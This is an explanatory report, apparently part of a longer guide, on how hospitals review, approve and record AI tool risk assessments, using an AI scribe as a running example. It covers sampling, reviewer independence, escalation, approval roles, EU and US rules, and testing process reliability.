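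Full review may also become less careful as the workload grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-loss fields, argues that review becomes nominal once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for language-model applications, cites repeated warnings that overloaded reviewers start signing off as a formality. Much of the independent testing of oversight methods has been done in simulations, so nobody knows at what workload this would happen to a hospital's reviewers.

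Selective review lets people spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. An equity specialist could spend an afternoon on a tool that affects treatment instead of ten minutes on each of twenty office programs. However, errors in the unchecked findings will remain. The hospital must also maintain its selection rules, and staff may assume that someone has checked a finding when nobody has.

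*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on applying responsible AI principles in working machine-learning systems. It notes the cost of continuous expert review and lists open questions about selective oversight: when to trigger it, which cases to send to people, who should review them, and how to settle disagreements. The studies gave human oversight relatively little attention, and few offered concrete ways to assign responsibility. They come from many industries and do not examine hospital committees. A hospital that chooses selective review will therefore have to write most of its own rules and test them.

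### How a false-low rating avoids review

The main weakness of selective review is that when the automated assessment rates a tool's risk too low, no specialist opens the file to correct the rating. A rating that is too high wastes only a few hours, because a reviewer opens the file and sees that the tool is harmless.

In the visit-note example, the software's false claim about testing lowered the hazard's scores. If those scores also helped set the tier, the scribe could get a light review. The equity specialist, who would have asked for the test results, would then never see the claim, and the error would stay in the assessment.

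*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, also argues that human oversight in general depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, so appointing competent people is not enough. Its experiment on routing outputs to reviewers covered only one task and one model, and it did not measure what reviewers decided.

#### What a random sample can find

One partial remedy is to review a random sample of low-tier tools in full. Suppose a hospital has 200 low-tier tools a year and 10 of them are wrongly rated low. If the hospital reviews 40 of the 200, or one in five, it will on average find two of the wrong ratings and miss the other eight.

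Some years it will find none. The chance that the first wrongly rated tool is outside the sample is 160/200. If it is, the chance for the next one is 159/199, and so on for all ten:

160/200 × 159/199 × … × 151/191 ≈ 0.10

In about one year in ten, the hospital would find no errors and might conclude that its tiers were accurate, even though 10 tools were in the wrong tier. A sample of 80 would cut the chance of finding no errors to about 0.5%, but it would still miss six wrong ratings on average.

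These figures hold only if reviewers always find a wrong rating when they do a full review. If they missed 40% of the wrong ratings they reviewed, they would find an average of 1.2 in the sample of 40, and the chance of finding none would rise to about 27%.

At five hours per review, the sample takes 200 hours. Reviewing the other 160 tools would take 800 more hours and find about eight more wrong ratings, or one every 100 hours. That could be a good use of time if one of the eight affects treatment, but a poor one if they all concern office software.

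#### Getting more from the sample

A wrong rating in the sample can help reviewers find others, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If reviewers find that the software treated a vendor's general promise as proof of testing, they can search the other low-tier files for similar promises. This could uncover several more errors in much less time than reviewing a second random sample.

A hospital can also choose some files deliberately, such as those where a low rating depends on a claim with no supporting passage. In Pinto and colleagues' study, models rated a vendor's answers as less risky than professionals did, which is a reason to look at such files early. The hospital still needs the random selection, because files chosen on suspicion do not show how common errors are among the rest.

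The easiest precaution is to have a person confirm the few facts that decide the tier. For the scribe, these might be whether it records patients, whether clinicians edit its drafts, and how many departments will use it. Someone who knows the clinic could answer in minutes without relying on the vendor's file. PAHO's rules against manual downgrading and in favour of the higher tier in cases of doubt also help, but only if someone notices the doubt, so they will not be triggered when the software gives a confident wrong answer.

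### Assigning reviewers by expertise

Even a tool in the right tier needs reviewers who can recognise its problems. The table shows how a hospital might divide the questions about an AI scribe.

| Reviewer | Example of a question to answer |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Do the drafts omit or invent anything that could change treatment? |
| Privacy officer | How long does the vendor keep the recordings, and what else may it use them for? |
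| Security specialist | Who could gain access to the recordings or alter the software? |
| Equity specialist | Are errors more common for patients with certain accents or languages? |
| Lawyer | Does the contract oblige the vendor to report faults and changes? |
| Patient representative | Would patients understand the recording and feel free to refuse it? |

Patient representatives are especially useful for questions that can't be answered from documents. For example, one of FAIR-AI's screening questions is whether the tool could damage trust between patients and the health system. Reviewers are unlikely to find the answer in a vendor's file, and a data scientist may have little basis for judging the question.

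This division assumes that the hospital has all these people. In CHIME's survey, only a quarter of committees included someone from ethics or bioethics. Wells and colleagues suggest that smaller health systems may need regional partnerships to handle high-risk tools, but they do not work out how these would operate.

#### Gaps between specialties

Even when each specialist reviews their own part well, the group can miss a hazard. Suppose a patient speaks through an interpreter, the interpreter makes a mistake, and the AI scribe copies it into the note. The clinician may have tested the scribe only on visits in English. The equity specialist may have asked how accurately it transcribes speech in each language, and here the transcription is accurate. Both could consider the mistake the responsibility of the interpreting service, which isn't part of the review.

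Software updates can cause a similar problem. A security specialist may want the vendor to install updates automatically, because delays leave known weaknesses open. The clinician has tested the current version and assumes it will stay the same. An update may make the notes worse, but neither person has agreed to repeat the clinical test afterward. At MD Anderson, the three highest-scoring hazards all involved this kind of confusion about who checks what.

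One person should read the whole assessment and write a name beside every hazard. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes a responsibility matrix, a table of who does each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. A blank cell in such a table shows where a hazard has no owner.

CHAI's intake statements are also useful for finding gaps, because they come from more than 800 questions in health systems' own questionnaires. The statements fall into 11 domains, including fairness, security, legal compliance and how the tool fits into people's work. No domain is named after privacy or patient views, so a hospital that assigned one reviewer to each domain would still have to decide who covers those subjects.

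A general question at the end can also help. FAIR-AI's last screening question is whether the reviewer has any other significant concern, and a yes sends the tool to in-depth review. If every specialist answered that question, the security specialist could raise a concern about interpreters without having to show that it relates to security.

### Why reviewers should work independently

A hospital may want two people to check each of the most important findings. The second person adds more when the two miss different errors.

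Suppose an assessment contains 100 errors and each reviewer misses 40% of them. The first reviewer misses 40. A second reviewer who works independently misses 40% of those, so 16 errors remain. But if the second reviewer copies the first one's judgement half the time, they miss 20 of the 40 by copying and another eight of the 20 they check themselves, so 28 remain. Copying halves the number of extra errors the second review catches, from 24 to 12.

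Two reviewers can also miss the same errors without speaking to each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer then misses 40 errors in total. Both reviewers miss 25 of the same errors, made up of 0.5 easy ones (10% of 10% of 50) and 24.5 hard ones (70% of 70% of 50). A hospital that assumed that the reviewers' misses were independent would expect 16.

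Independent first ratings stop reviewers from copying each other or the software. They don't help catch errors that both reviewers find hard to spot, so it also helps to choose people with different training or give them different evidence. One could read the vendor's validation report while the other calls a hospital that already uses the tool.

A second AI model is a weak substitute for a second person if it resembles the first model. *Beyond accuracy* tested several configurations from one model family and notes as a limitation that their agreement is not independent evidence. Afrasyab's results suggest some caution even when models from different companies agree.

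#### Reviewers with a stake in the tool

Reviewers may also share an interest in the outcome. For Tier 3 tools, PAHO requires a review team that excludes the project lead and main developers. The team must document its review and declare any conflicts of interest. Joyce and colleagues similarly recommend separate deployment and governance teams.

FAIR-AI gives a larger role to the business owner, who requested the tool. The business owner and the data science team decide together how serious the possible harms are, and they consult other experts when necessary. Their discussion can change a screening answer and move the tool back to low risk.

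It makes sense to involve the business owner, who knows how staff will use the tool and can correct a data scientist who has misunderstood it. But the business owner also wants the tool, and moving it to the low-risk tier means the committee won't review it. A hospital could let the business owner supply facts and have someone with no stake in the project decide whether those facts justify a lower tier.

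### What to do when reviewers disagree

Reviewers can disagree even when they follow written rules. Two authors screened studies for Nirujan and colleagues' review using a table of inclusion and exclusion criteria. Their agreement on the full texts was low, with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts by discussion. Because they also published the kappa, readers know that the criteria were ambiguous, which the final list of studies would not have shown.

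Hospital reviewers should likewise record separate ratings, with the evidence for each, before they talk. For example, if the scribe may be less accurate for some patients, a clinician might rate the severity of that hazard at 4 and an equity specialist at 8. An average of 6 would represent neither view and would hide the disagreement from the committee.

The two should then work out which part of the finding they disagree about. Here the clinician gave a low score because doctors correct the drafts before signing them, while the equity specialist assumed that many doctors sign without reading closely. The hospital could investigate this factual question in a pilot by comparing the drafts with the signed notes to see how often doctors correct errors. Other disagreements come from missing documents, and reviewers can avoid arguing over guesses by sending the file back to the vendor. Wells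 and colleagues found that many AI tools lacked the evidence needed to support their use, and recommended that staff who screen requests have the power to reject those without adequate documentation.

Some disagreements will remain because people weigh the same harm differently. In those cases, the assessment should keep both ratings, the reviewers' names and the reason for the dissent. The committee can then see that the score is uncertain, and if a patient is later harmed, the hospital can check whether anyone foresaw it.

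Reviewers also need an escalation rule, written before any dispute begins. *LAAF* describes an escalation pathway as a set of triggers, named parties and response times. For example, if two reviewers still disagree on a tool's tier after one discussion, a hospital might assign the higher tier and send both ratings to the committee chair within five working days. Whoever has final authority then decides.

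A fixed escalation rule protects a junior reviewer who disagrees with a senior colleague, because the case is escalated to the committee without anyone's permission. FAIR-AI, for example, sends all high-risk tools to the committee. Too many escalations would overload the committee, so the hospital should count them and adjust the trigger if most turn out to be trivial.

Sometimes the committee will let a tool proceed on condition that someone resolves the dispute, for example by testing the scribe on visits with interpreters. PAHO's rules for conditional authorisation would suit these cases. Under them, each condition has a named person responsible and a deadline of at most 90 days in Tier 2 or 60 days in Tier 3, and the oversight authority must verify in writing that the work is complete before full deployment.

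## Who approves the final assessment

After reviewers have checked the findings and recorded their disagreements, someone has to approve the final assessment. "Approval" can refer to five different acts, and one signature often covers all of them.

### Five acts behind one signature

Completing an assessment means filling in every required part. Confirming its accuracy means checking the claims against evidence and correcting any that are wrong. Accepting the residual risk means deciding, with the authority to do so, that the hospital may take the risk that remains after the planned safeguards are in place. Authorising use means permitting a stated version of the tool to be switched on in a stated place. Answering for the outcome means having to explain what happened and put it right if the tool harms a patient.

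Approving an assessment is different from approving a tool. A committee can accept an assessment as accurate and still reject the tool because of the assessment's findings.

The table shows who could perform each act for the AI scribe in the visit-note example.

| Act | Who could do it | What their signature would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the assessment | The deployment team, starting from the software's draft | Every part has an entry, including "not stated" where the vendor left something out |
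| Confirming accuracy | The reviewers, each for their own findings | The reviewer opened the vendor's file, and it supports the claims |
| Accepting the residual risk | The chief medical officer | The hospital will tolerate the remaining chance of less accurate notes for some patients |
| Authorising use | The governance committee | Clinicians in two named clinics may use version 4.2 |
| Answering for the outcome | The head of outpatient services | This person monitors the scribe, responds to harm and can switch it off |

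If one signature covers everything, nobody can tell which of these acts took place. In the visit-note example, the software's false claim about testing gave the hazard a score of 42 instead of 280. A chief medical officer who signs that assessment accepts a much smaller risk than patients face. When someone discovers the false claim, the hospital should treat the acceptance as void and ask for a new decision.

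A small hospital may not have a different person for each of the five acts. It matters most that whoever writes the assessment does not also confirm its accuracy, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. One person can more safely both accept the risk and answer for the outcome, since someone who will have to explain a failure has a reason to read the assessment carefully. Software can help complete an assessment and find passages to check, but it cannot be held accountable by a patient's family or a court.

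Published templates do not always separate checking an assessment, accepting the risk and approving the tool. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) contains a model policy with a seven-step assessment process. Staff record "residual risk acceptance" in step four, before the committee decides on the tool in step five, and the policy does not specify who accepts the risk. A 13-item deployment checklist covers whether staff have completed the risk assessment and whether the committee has approved higher-risk tools, but not whether anyone has checked the assessment's claims. The form ends with two lines for names, titles and dates, but does not specify what either person is signing for.

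### Four ways to arrange approval

No study appears to have compared different approval arrangements for AI risk assessments, so the case for each one rests mainly on reasoning.

#### A committee vote

A vote lets people with different knowledge contribute to the decision. Clinicians know whether their colleagues will really edit the scribe's drafts, and the privacy officer knows what the vendor may do with the recordings. A vote also means that a department head who wants the tool has to persuade people who gain nothing from it.

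The typical failure is diffuse responsibility, where each member assumes that someone else has checked the facts, as in the highest-scoring hazards at MD Anderson. Suppose a committee has 12 members, and each has a 10% chance of opening the vendor's file to check a particular claim. The chance that nobody opens it is 0.9^12, or about 28%. If one member is assigned to check the claim and does so 95% of the time, the chance falls to 5%. These figures are invented, and 10% is probably too high, because people who expect others to look may look less often themselves.

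Committees also have little time. One that meets for two hours a month and receives 12 requests has ten minutes for each. With a reliable assessment, members may be able to decide in that time where the hospital should use a tool, but they can't also check whether the assessment is reliable. Named reviewers should therefore confirm its accuracy before the meeting.

#### One accountable executive

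When one executive approves a tool, staff know whom to ask about it later, and the decision does not have to wait for a monthly committee meeting. An executive who controls a budget can also pay for a safeguard, such as an analyst who compares an AI scribe's drafts with the signed notes, while a committee may only be able to recommend one.

The typical failure comes from a conflict of interest. A chief information officer who has promised savings from the scribe has a reason to accept a low risk score without asking how the software produced it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide could make this more likely, because it makes the executive sponsor of a hospital's AI programme responsible for setting direction, allocating resources and ensuring accountability for governance decisions. The same person could then be promoting AI and answering for the checks on it.

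An executive may also know too little about the subject to question an assessment, and so sign whatever staff prepare. Executive approval works best when other people have confirmed the facts and the executive's own targets do not depend on the tool.

#### A qualified safety officer

A safety officer is a clinician with training in risk management who signs the safety documents for a system. The officer can recognise a severity score that makes no clinical sense, or a safeguard that busy staff will ignore. Professional registration gives them some protection against pressure, because signing something unsafe could put their career at risk.

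The arrangement fails when the officer has responsibility but no power. Other people choose the scribe, set the budget and announce the launch date, and the officer receives the assessment a week before the launch. If a patient is later harmed, colleagues can blame the officer for signing the assessment. To prevent this, the hospital needs to let the officer stop a launch and report to someone other than the tool's sponsor.

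Clinical training also does not qualify someone to judge a contract or a security test. The officer can confirm the clinical findings, but other specialists have to confirm the rest.

#### Delegated approval for low-risk tools

A committee that votes on every low-risk tool, such as a spelling checker, will have less time for tools that affect treatment. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's model policy puts the most dangerous tools in Tier 1, the reverse of the Pan American Health Organization's numbering. Under this policy, the committee approves tools in Tiers 1 and 2, a department reviews those in Tier 3, and Tier 4 tools need only an entry in the inventory, a lightweight assessment and standard IT controls.

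Delegation fails when a tool has a false-low rating, because the error also changes who approves the tool. The same guide has a form that scores a proposed use from 0 to 3 on five features: patient safety, influence over clinical decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and equity. A total of 5 to 8 is medium risk and 9 to 12 is high risk. A careful reviewer might score the scribe like this:

2 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 9

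The scribe would be high risk, and the committee would decide. If someone believed the software's false claim about testing and lowered the equity score from 2 to 1, the total would be 8. Assuming the hospital treats "medium" on this form as "moderate" in the policy, the scribe would then need only a department review, possibly by the department that asked for it.

A hospital can limit the risk of delegating approval by listing what a delegate may not approve. The list could include any tool that records patients or writes in the medical record, and any tool the delegate's own department requested. Delegates also need the right to send a doubtful case to the committee without justifying the referral.

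#### Combining them

These arrangements suit different steps, so a hospital can use more than one. For the scribe, specialists and a safety officer could confirm the findings, one executive with no stake in the project could accept the residual risk, and the committee could authorise use. A delegate could approve low-risk tools within written limits. Dividing approval this way adds signatures and some delay, which is hard to justify for an office program but reasonable for a tool that drafts medical notes.

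### What the responsibility matrices and charter assign

The responsibility matrix in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's April 2026 guide to third-party AI covers 36 activities, from first justifying a tool to retiring it. A hospital that adopted the matrix unchanged would have some trouble determining who approves each one.

In 15 of the 36 rows, more than one party is accountable. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer, for example, share accountability for evaluating a model's risks, including bias. If the evaluation is wrong, each can reasonably say that the other was supposed to catch the mistake. Clinical leaders are listed only as people to consult, even for testing an update to a clinical system.

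The row on verification and validation gives the business owner a conflict of interest, because the owner wants the tool, helps test whether it works, and is the only party accountable for the result. No row covers accepting the residual risk.

The matrix in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's later governance guide is an improvement. It makes the chief medical officer or chief medical information officer accountable for clinical validation and bias testing, and the governance committee accountable for approving a tool's readiness to go live. The guide also requires clinical representatives to have authority over decisions that affect care, not just an advisory role. But this matrix has no row for residual risk either.

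The closest entry is for a "risk appetite statement", in which the board sets out how much risk the organisation will take with AI. The chief executive and the board are accountable for it. According to the guide, the statement should cover how much autonomy a clinical tool may have without the board specifically knowing about it, and what level of AI-related safety events is acceptable. A hospital could use these limits to decide when an executive may accept a risk and when the board must decide.

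#### The model committee charter

The guide's charter template lets the hospital choose whether the committee has "decision-making" or "advisory" authority over approving AI systems, accepting risk and granting exceptions. An advisory committee can confirm and recommend, but someone else must accept the risk and authorise use, and the template has no space to name that person.

The template lets the hospital set the quorum, which must include clinical, security and privacy representation. A meeting can therefore go ahead without anyone who represents patients or specialises in equity. The template has no rule on how many votes a proposal needs, what happens in a tie, or when members must withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

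The charter also leaves out part of the guide's advice on conflicts between clinical benefit and cybersecurity. The guide's main text disqualifies any tool with an unmitigated security risk that could compromise patient safety, whatever its clinical benefit. If a risk does not directly threaten patients, the committee may record that it accepts the risk, with extra safeguards and a timetable for fixing the problem. The charter still puts patient safety first and lets the committee accept other risks with safeguards, but it omits the disqualification rule and the timetable.

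Three people led the work on the guide. Two work for companies that sell technology to hospitals, Censinet and Google, and the third works for a health system, McLaren Health. Hospitals can still use the templates, but they should fill these gaps themselves first.

### What the law requires and what is voluntary

Most rules on human oversight cover the use of a clinical tool rather than the approval of its risk assessment. For the scribe, oversight means that someone watches what it writes and can correct it. Whoever approves the assessment has to decide whether it is accurate, usually before anyone uses the scribe. A hospital could therefore meet every legal duty to oversee the tool while relying on an assessment that nobody had checked.

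#### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, are relevant to hospitals. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 27 requires some of those organisations, including public bodies, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

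None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage of patients. They start on 2 August 2028 for products covered by existing EU safety laws. According to the National Law Review, these products include medical devices. Article 27 covers only the Annex III uses, so a hospital would not need a fundamental rights assessment for an AI tool that is high risk solely because it is a medical device.

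An AI scribe may not count as high risk. A system can be high risk if it is a "safety component" of a product, but the European Union's amending regulation narrows that term to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only assist users, save time or add convenience do not qualify. A scribe that its vendor sells as a way to reduce typing would seem to fall outside the definition, although it could still be high risk if it were itself a medical device that needed outside certification.

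Two other changes affect hospitals now or soon. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, where previously they had the stricter duty to ensure it. The regulation also extends a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Hospitals that use AI systems can rely on it, as can the companies that provide them, and a European hospital might need it to measure the scribe's errors by ethnic group.

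#### US federal hospitals

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that binds federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals nationwide, but not private hospitals. The guidance treats an AI use as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees those decisions. Each agency must have a process for independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk.

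This arrangement separates confirming the assessment from accepting the risk. Agencies must assign risk acceptance to trained, accountable officials at the lowest appropriate level, and the guidance encourages them to choose officials who answer for the results of the AI use. Accepting the risk is also separate from authorising the underlying computer system.

The VA's experience shows how an instruction to delegate can change as people pass it on. According to U.S. Medicine, a VA AI leader told the department's inspector general that staff had read the guidance as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That wording leaves out the requirement that the official be trained and accountable. The inspector general argued that the AI tools in its report were high-impact because they were used in clinical care, even though they were considered minimally risky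 for veterans. It also sent VA physicians an advisory based on its preliminary findings.

#### England's clinical safety standard

In England, the standard DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy health IT systems, and NHS England has treated it as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The 2018 version requires the organisation to name a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The organisation must also keep a log of hazards and produce a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use.

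This standard comes closer than the other rules described here to governing the assessment itself. It requires a sound hazard log whether a person or a language model writes the first draft. The standard deals with clinical safety, so a hospital still needs other people to judge privacy, contracts and cost.

#### Voluntary guidance

Both of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guides are voluntary. The governance guide uses "must" for some practices, but these are only baseline recommendations that organisations can turn into internal rules. Once a hospital adopts them as policy, its staff have to follow them.

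The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has also published voluntary guidance with CHAI. HIT Consultant reports that CHAI has since released governance playbooks developed by more than 150 people from over 100 organisations. The playbooks map to an AI certification that the Joint Commission was still developing in May 2026. The certification will be voluntary and separate from the accreditation hospitals already hold. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to expect AI-specific accreditation requirements, and notes that standards on patient safety and performance improvement already touch on clinical AI.

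Other laws still apply when an AI rule is voluntary or has not yet taken effect. For example, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in US health programmes, and an AI system with unequal effects could attract scrutiny under it, according to the governance guide. An executive can accept the risk that the scribe will sometimes make mistakes but cannot authorise the hospital to break the law, so a committee should ask its lawyers about a hazard like uneven accuracy before anyone signs a risk acceptance.

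### Four hard cases

#### A split committee

Suppose the committee votes six to five in favour of the scribe, with the equity specialist voting against. The chair could declare the scribe approved, but the vote does not show what the members disagreed about.

If committee members disagree about whether the vendor tested the AI scribe across patient groups, a reviewer should reopen the file before the committee votes. If everyone accepts the facts but some members find the risk too high, whoever has the authority to accept the risk should read the objections and then decide. If members disagree about how widely to use the scribe, they may be able to agree on using it in fewer clinics.

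The Health Sector Coordinating Council's charter lets the chief medical officer or chief medical information officer, the chief information security officer and the privacy officer take an unresolved dispute to senior executives. It does not give this right to an equity specialist, a patient representative or a patient safety officer. The person who best understands a hazard may therefore have to persuade one of those officers to escalate it. A hospital could correct this by letting any committee member escalate a written objection about harm to patients.

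#### A chair who sponsors the tool

Suppose the committee's chair is the chief medical information officer, who also requested the scribe. The chair decides when and for how long the committee discusses the scribe and, in some committees, breaks ties. Even a scrupulous chair may be too ready to believe a favourable assessment.

A chair with a conflict of interest should declare it in writing, hand the meeting to a deputy for that item, answer questions of fact, and then leave before the discussion and vote. The chair should also have no part in confirming the assessment or accepting the risk. If the committee needs a clinical member for a valid meeting, the chair's departure might leave it without one, so the hospital should appoint substitutes in advance.

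The other arrangements have the same weakness. When the accountable executive is the sponsor, another executive of equal or higher rank has to decide. A safety officer who reports to the sponsor must report to someone else for that assessment. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that in a small hospital, an existing leader, such as the chief information officer, could coordinate AI governance part-time. Since that officer may also buy and install the tools, the hospital might ask a neighbouring hospital to confirm its higher-risk assessments.

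The hospital itself may have an interest, for example because it helped to develop the product, owns shares in the vendor or receives a discount for acting as a reference customer. Every committee member then has a mild conflict, so replacing the chair will not remove it. The record should state the interest, and an outside reviewer could check the most important findings.

#### Conditions that nobody meets

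On 1 March, the committee allows the scribe in two clinics on condition that the vendor supplies results by patient group within 60 days. By 30 April, the vendor has supplied no results but says the analysis is nearly ready. Clinicians have grown used to the scribe.

A decision that ends permission on 30 April unless the committee renews it is safer than one that lets permission continue until someone withdraws it. With an end date, the people who want the scribe have to explain why the hospital should continue without the results. Otherwise, the members who are worried have to win a vote to take away a tool their colleagues like. An end date does require a plan for clinicians to go back to writing notes themselves at short notice.

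The governance guide's model policy allows "conditional approval" without requiring a deadline, an owner for each condition or an end date. It does require an expiry date for exceptions to the policy. A hospital could apply that rule to conditional approvals too.

A committee may have good reason to extend a deadline, for example if the vendor has recruited most of the patients it needs for the analysis. It should do so through a new decision that states what has changed, how long the extension lasts and whether the person who accepted the risk still accepts it. After two or three extensions, the committee should probably assume the vendor cannot meet the condition and decide whether it would have approved the scribe without that condition.

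#### A vendor update after approval

If the vendor replaces the language model inside the scribe in June, the new model may write better notes overall but leave out more details from some visits. The hospital approved version 4.2, so the hospital's assessment would then describe a product that clinicians no longer use.

The contract largely determines whether the hospital learns of an update in time to act on it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's third-party guide offers a clause that requires release notes at least 30 days before a planned update, a trial in the hospital's test environment, and support for returning to the previous version. The clause also lets the hospital delay or reject an update that fails its tests. A vendor that runs the scribe on its own servers and updates every customer at once may refuse these terms, and the hospital should find out whether it will before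 accepting the risk.

If the US Food and Drug Administration regulates an AI tool as a medical device, the vendor may hold an authorised change plan, which allows specified updates after the tool is on the market. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to find out what the plan covers. An update within the plan may be lawful without a new decision by the regulator, but the hospital still has to check whether its own assessment is still accurate.

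The guides are vague about who decides this. The third-party guide's model policy says only that the hospital should re-evaluate a tool if the technology or its intended use changes. The governance guide has a checklist for confirming the version, obtaining clinical sign-off, testing the tool's connections and access controls, comparing sample cases with earlier results, and checking that monitoring still works. But its matrix makes the chief information officer and the AI programme lead accountable for these checks, and the committee that authorised the tool is only informed.

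A workable rule is to reopen the acts that the update affects. If the update corrects the colour of a button, the technology owner can record it. A new language model could change any finding about accuracy, so the reviewers should reconfirm those findings. If the residual risk rises or a new hazard appears, the executive has to decide again whether to accept the risk. If the vendor adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, the scribe has a new use, and the committee should start again with a full assessment.

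Updates can also affect the software that drafts the assessment. If staff rerun that software after an update to the scribe, it may reword or remove findings unrelated to the change. Reviewers should compare the new draft with the approved one line by line, because an unexplained deletion could hide a hazard the hospital had agreed to monitor.

### The approval record

The record should let someone who was not at the meeting tell what each person approved and on what evidence. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's charter requires committees to document minutes, decisions, risk acceptances and exceptions, and elsewhere the guide calls for a validation report, a version record and sign-offs. Those requirements leave out most of the details needed in the four hard cases. The table shows a fuller record, with invented entries for the scribe.

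| Part of the record | Entry for the scribe |
|---|---|
| Tool, version and permitted use | Version 4.2, for visits without an interpreter in two named clinics |
| Assessment | Fixed copy dated 1 March, with the name and version of the software that drafted it |
| Findings checked | The equity specialist compared the claim about testing with the vendor's file and changed it to "no results by patient group" |
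| Findings not checked | The vendor's figures on system downtime |
| Main residual risk | Less accurate notes for some patients: severity 7, occurrence 4, detectability 5, after monthly comparison of drafts with signed notes |
| Risk acceptance | The chief medical officer's name, reasons, date and source of authority |
| Interests | The chair requested the scribe and left before the vote |
| Decision | Six for and five against, with the written objections attached |
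| Conditions and end date | The head of outpatient services must obtain results by patient group by 30 April, when permission ends unless the committee renews it |
| Events that require reapproval | A new language model, a new patient group, a new use or a serious incident |
| Person who answers for the outcome | The head of outpatient services, who can switch the scribe off |

The entry for unchecked findings may be the hardest to obtain, because it makes the assessment look unfinished. It is also one of the most useful, since the person accepting the risk can use it to request another check before signing, and a later investigator can use it to tell a reviewer's mistake from a claim nobody examined.

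The hospital should store the approved assessment as a fixed copy. Some software updates its scores or summaries when new information arrives, so a link to the live page could later show a version that nobody approved. The live page can still be useful for monitoring, and a large change in a score is a good reason to reconsider the approval.

A low-risk tool does not need all of this. A delegate could record the tool, its version, the facts that put it in the low tier, who confirmed them and the date of the next review. If one of those facts later proves false, the delegated approval should end, and the tool should go to whoever decides on tools in its correct tier.

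## How to test whether the process is reliable

A committee may approve wrong assessments even when the hospital has named its reviewers, written clear approval rules and kept complete records. To find out how often this happens, the hospital has to test the process on cases whose answers it knows or can carefully work out. The test methods come mostly from related tasks, such as grading chatbots and ranking hazards in radiotherapy.

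### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated assessments of the same case agree, and validity is the degree to which an assessment is correct. Software that always gives a hazard a severity of 3 is perfectly reliable, but if careful experts would give it a 7, the software is wrong every time. Poor reliability still limits validity, because if the software rates the same tool low risk on Monday and high risk on Tuesday, at least one rating is wrong.

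A hospital needs to ask about both properties for the software, for the reviewers and for the whole process.

| | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Does the same vendor file produce the same findings on every run? | Do the findings match the file and the view of careful experts? |
| Reviewers | Do two reviewers, or one reviewer a month apart, judge a finding the same way? | Do reviewers reject wrong findings and keep right ones? |
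| Whole process | Would another team with the same software reach the same final assessment? | Does the final assessment contain the important hazards, with sound scores? |

Unreliable software may do little harm if reviewers correct its errors, but even excellent reviewers make no difference if their corrections never reach the summary the committee reads.

An assessment can also pass one test of validity and fail another. Shebl and colleagues sent a researcher to shadow pharmacists for two weeks, and she found that both hospital teams had mapped the main steps of antibiotic treatment correctly. But a consultant from outside both teams pointed out possible failures that the assessments had left out, such as not checking for allergies. A hospital that checked only the process map would have missed these omissions.

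### A reference set when experts disagree

To measure validity, testers need a reference set, a collection of cases with answers that they treat as correct. These answers are fairly easy to establish for factual findings. For example, two careful readers can usually determine whether the vendor's file contains error rates for patients who use an interpreter.

Scores are much harder to agree on. At a UK radiotherapy centre described in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff separately scored 34 possible failures from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. For 17 of the 34, their scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. Averaging hides this spread. In one group of raters in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest individual risk priority number was 320, but the highest average was 207.

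Some disagreements have a good explanation. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compares two institutions that use the same type of radiation treatment. A corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time ranked as the worst failure at one and fifteenth at the other, largely because the second institution rechecks the manual calculation and measures the dose in every patient. Both rankings may be right, so a hospital can borrow another's list of hazards for its reference set but should have its own staff score them.

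#### Scoring without forced consensus

A hospital could copy the procedure that nine physicists from different Ontario cancer centres used in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026). Each physicist first scored the failures alone. The group then discussed the results, particularly failures where any score had a standard deviation above three. They explained how their centres worked and rewrote vague descriptions of failures as concrete scenarios, which narrowed the spread of scores. Afterwards, each physicist could choose whether to revise their scores. They still disagreed about detectability, probably because their centres have different equipment and checks.

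The physicists' final list had 63 failures, which they sorted with a look-up table from the car industry that gives severity the most weight. Eight failures counted as high risk when they used average scores, 38 when they used the highest score anyone had given on each scale, and seven when they combined the highest severity with the lowest occurrence and the average detectability. Software tested against these three reference sets could look too cautious on one and too lenient on another, so the hospital should choose the rule for combining scores before it sees the software's output.

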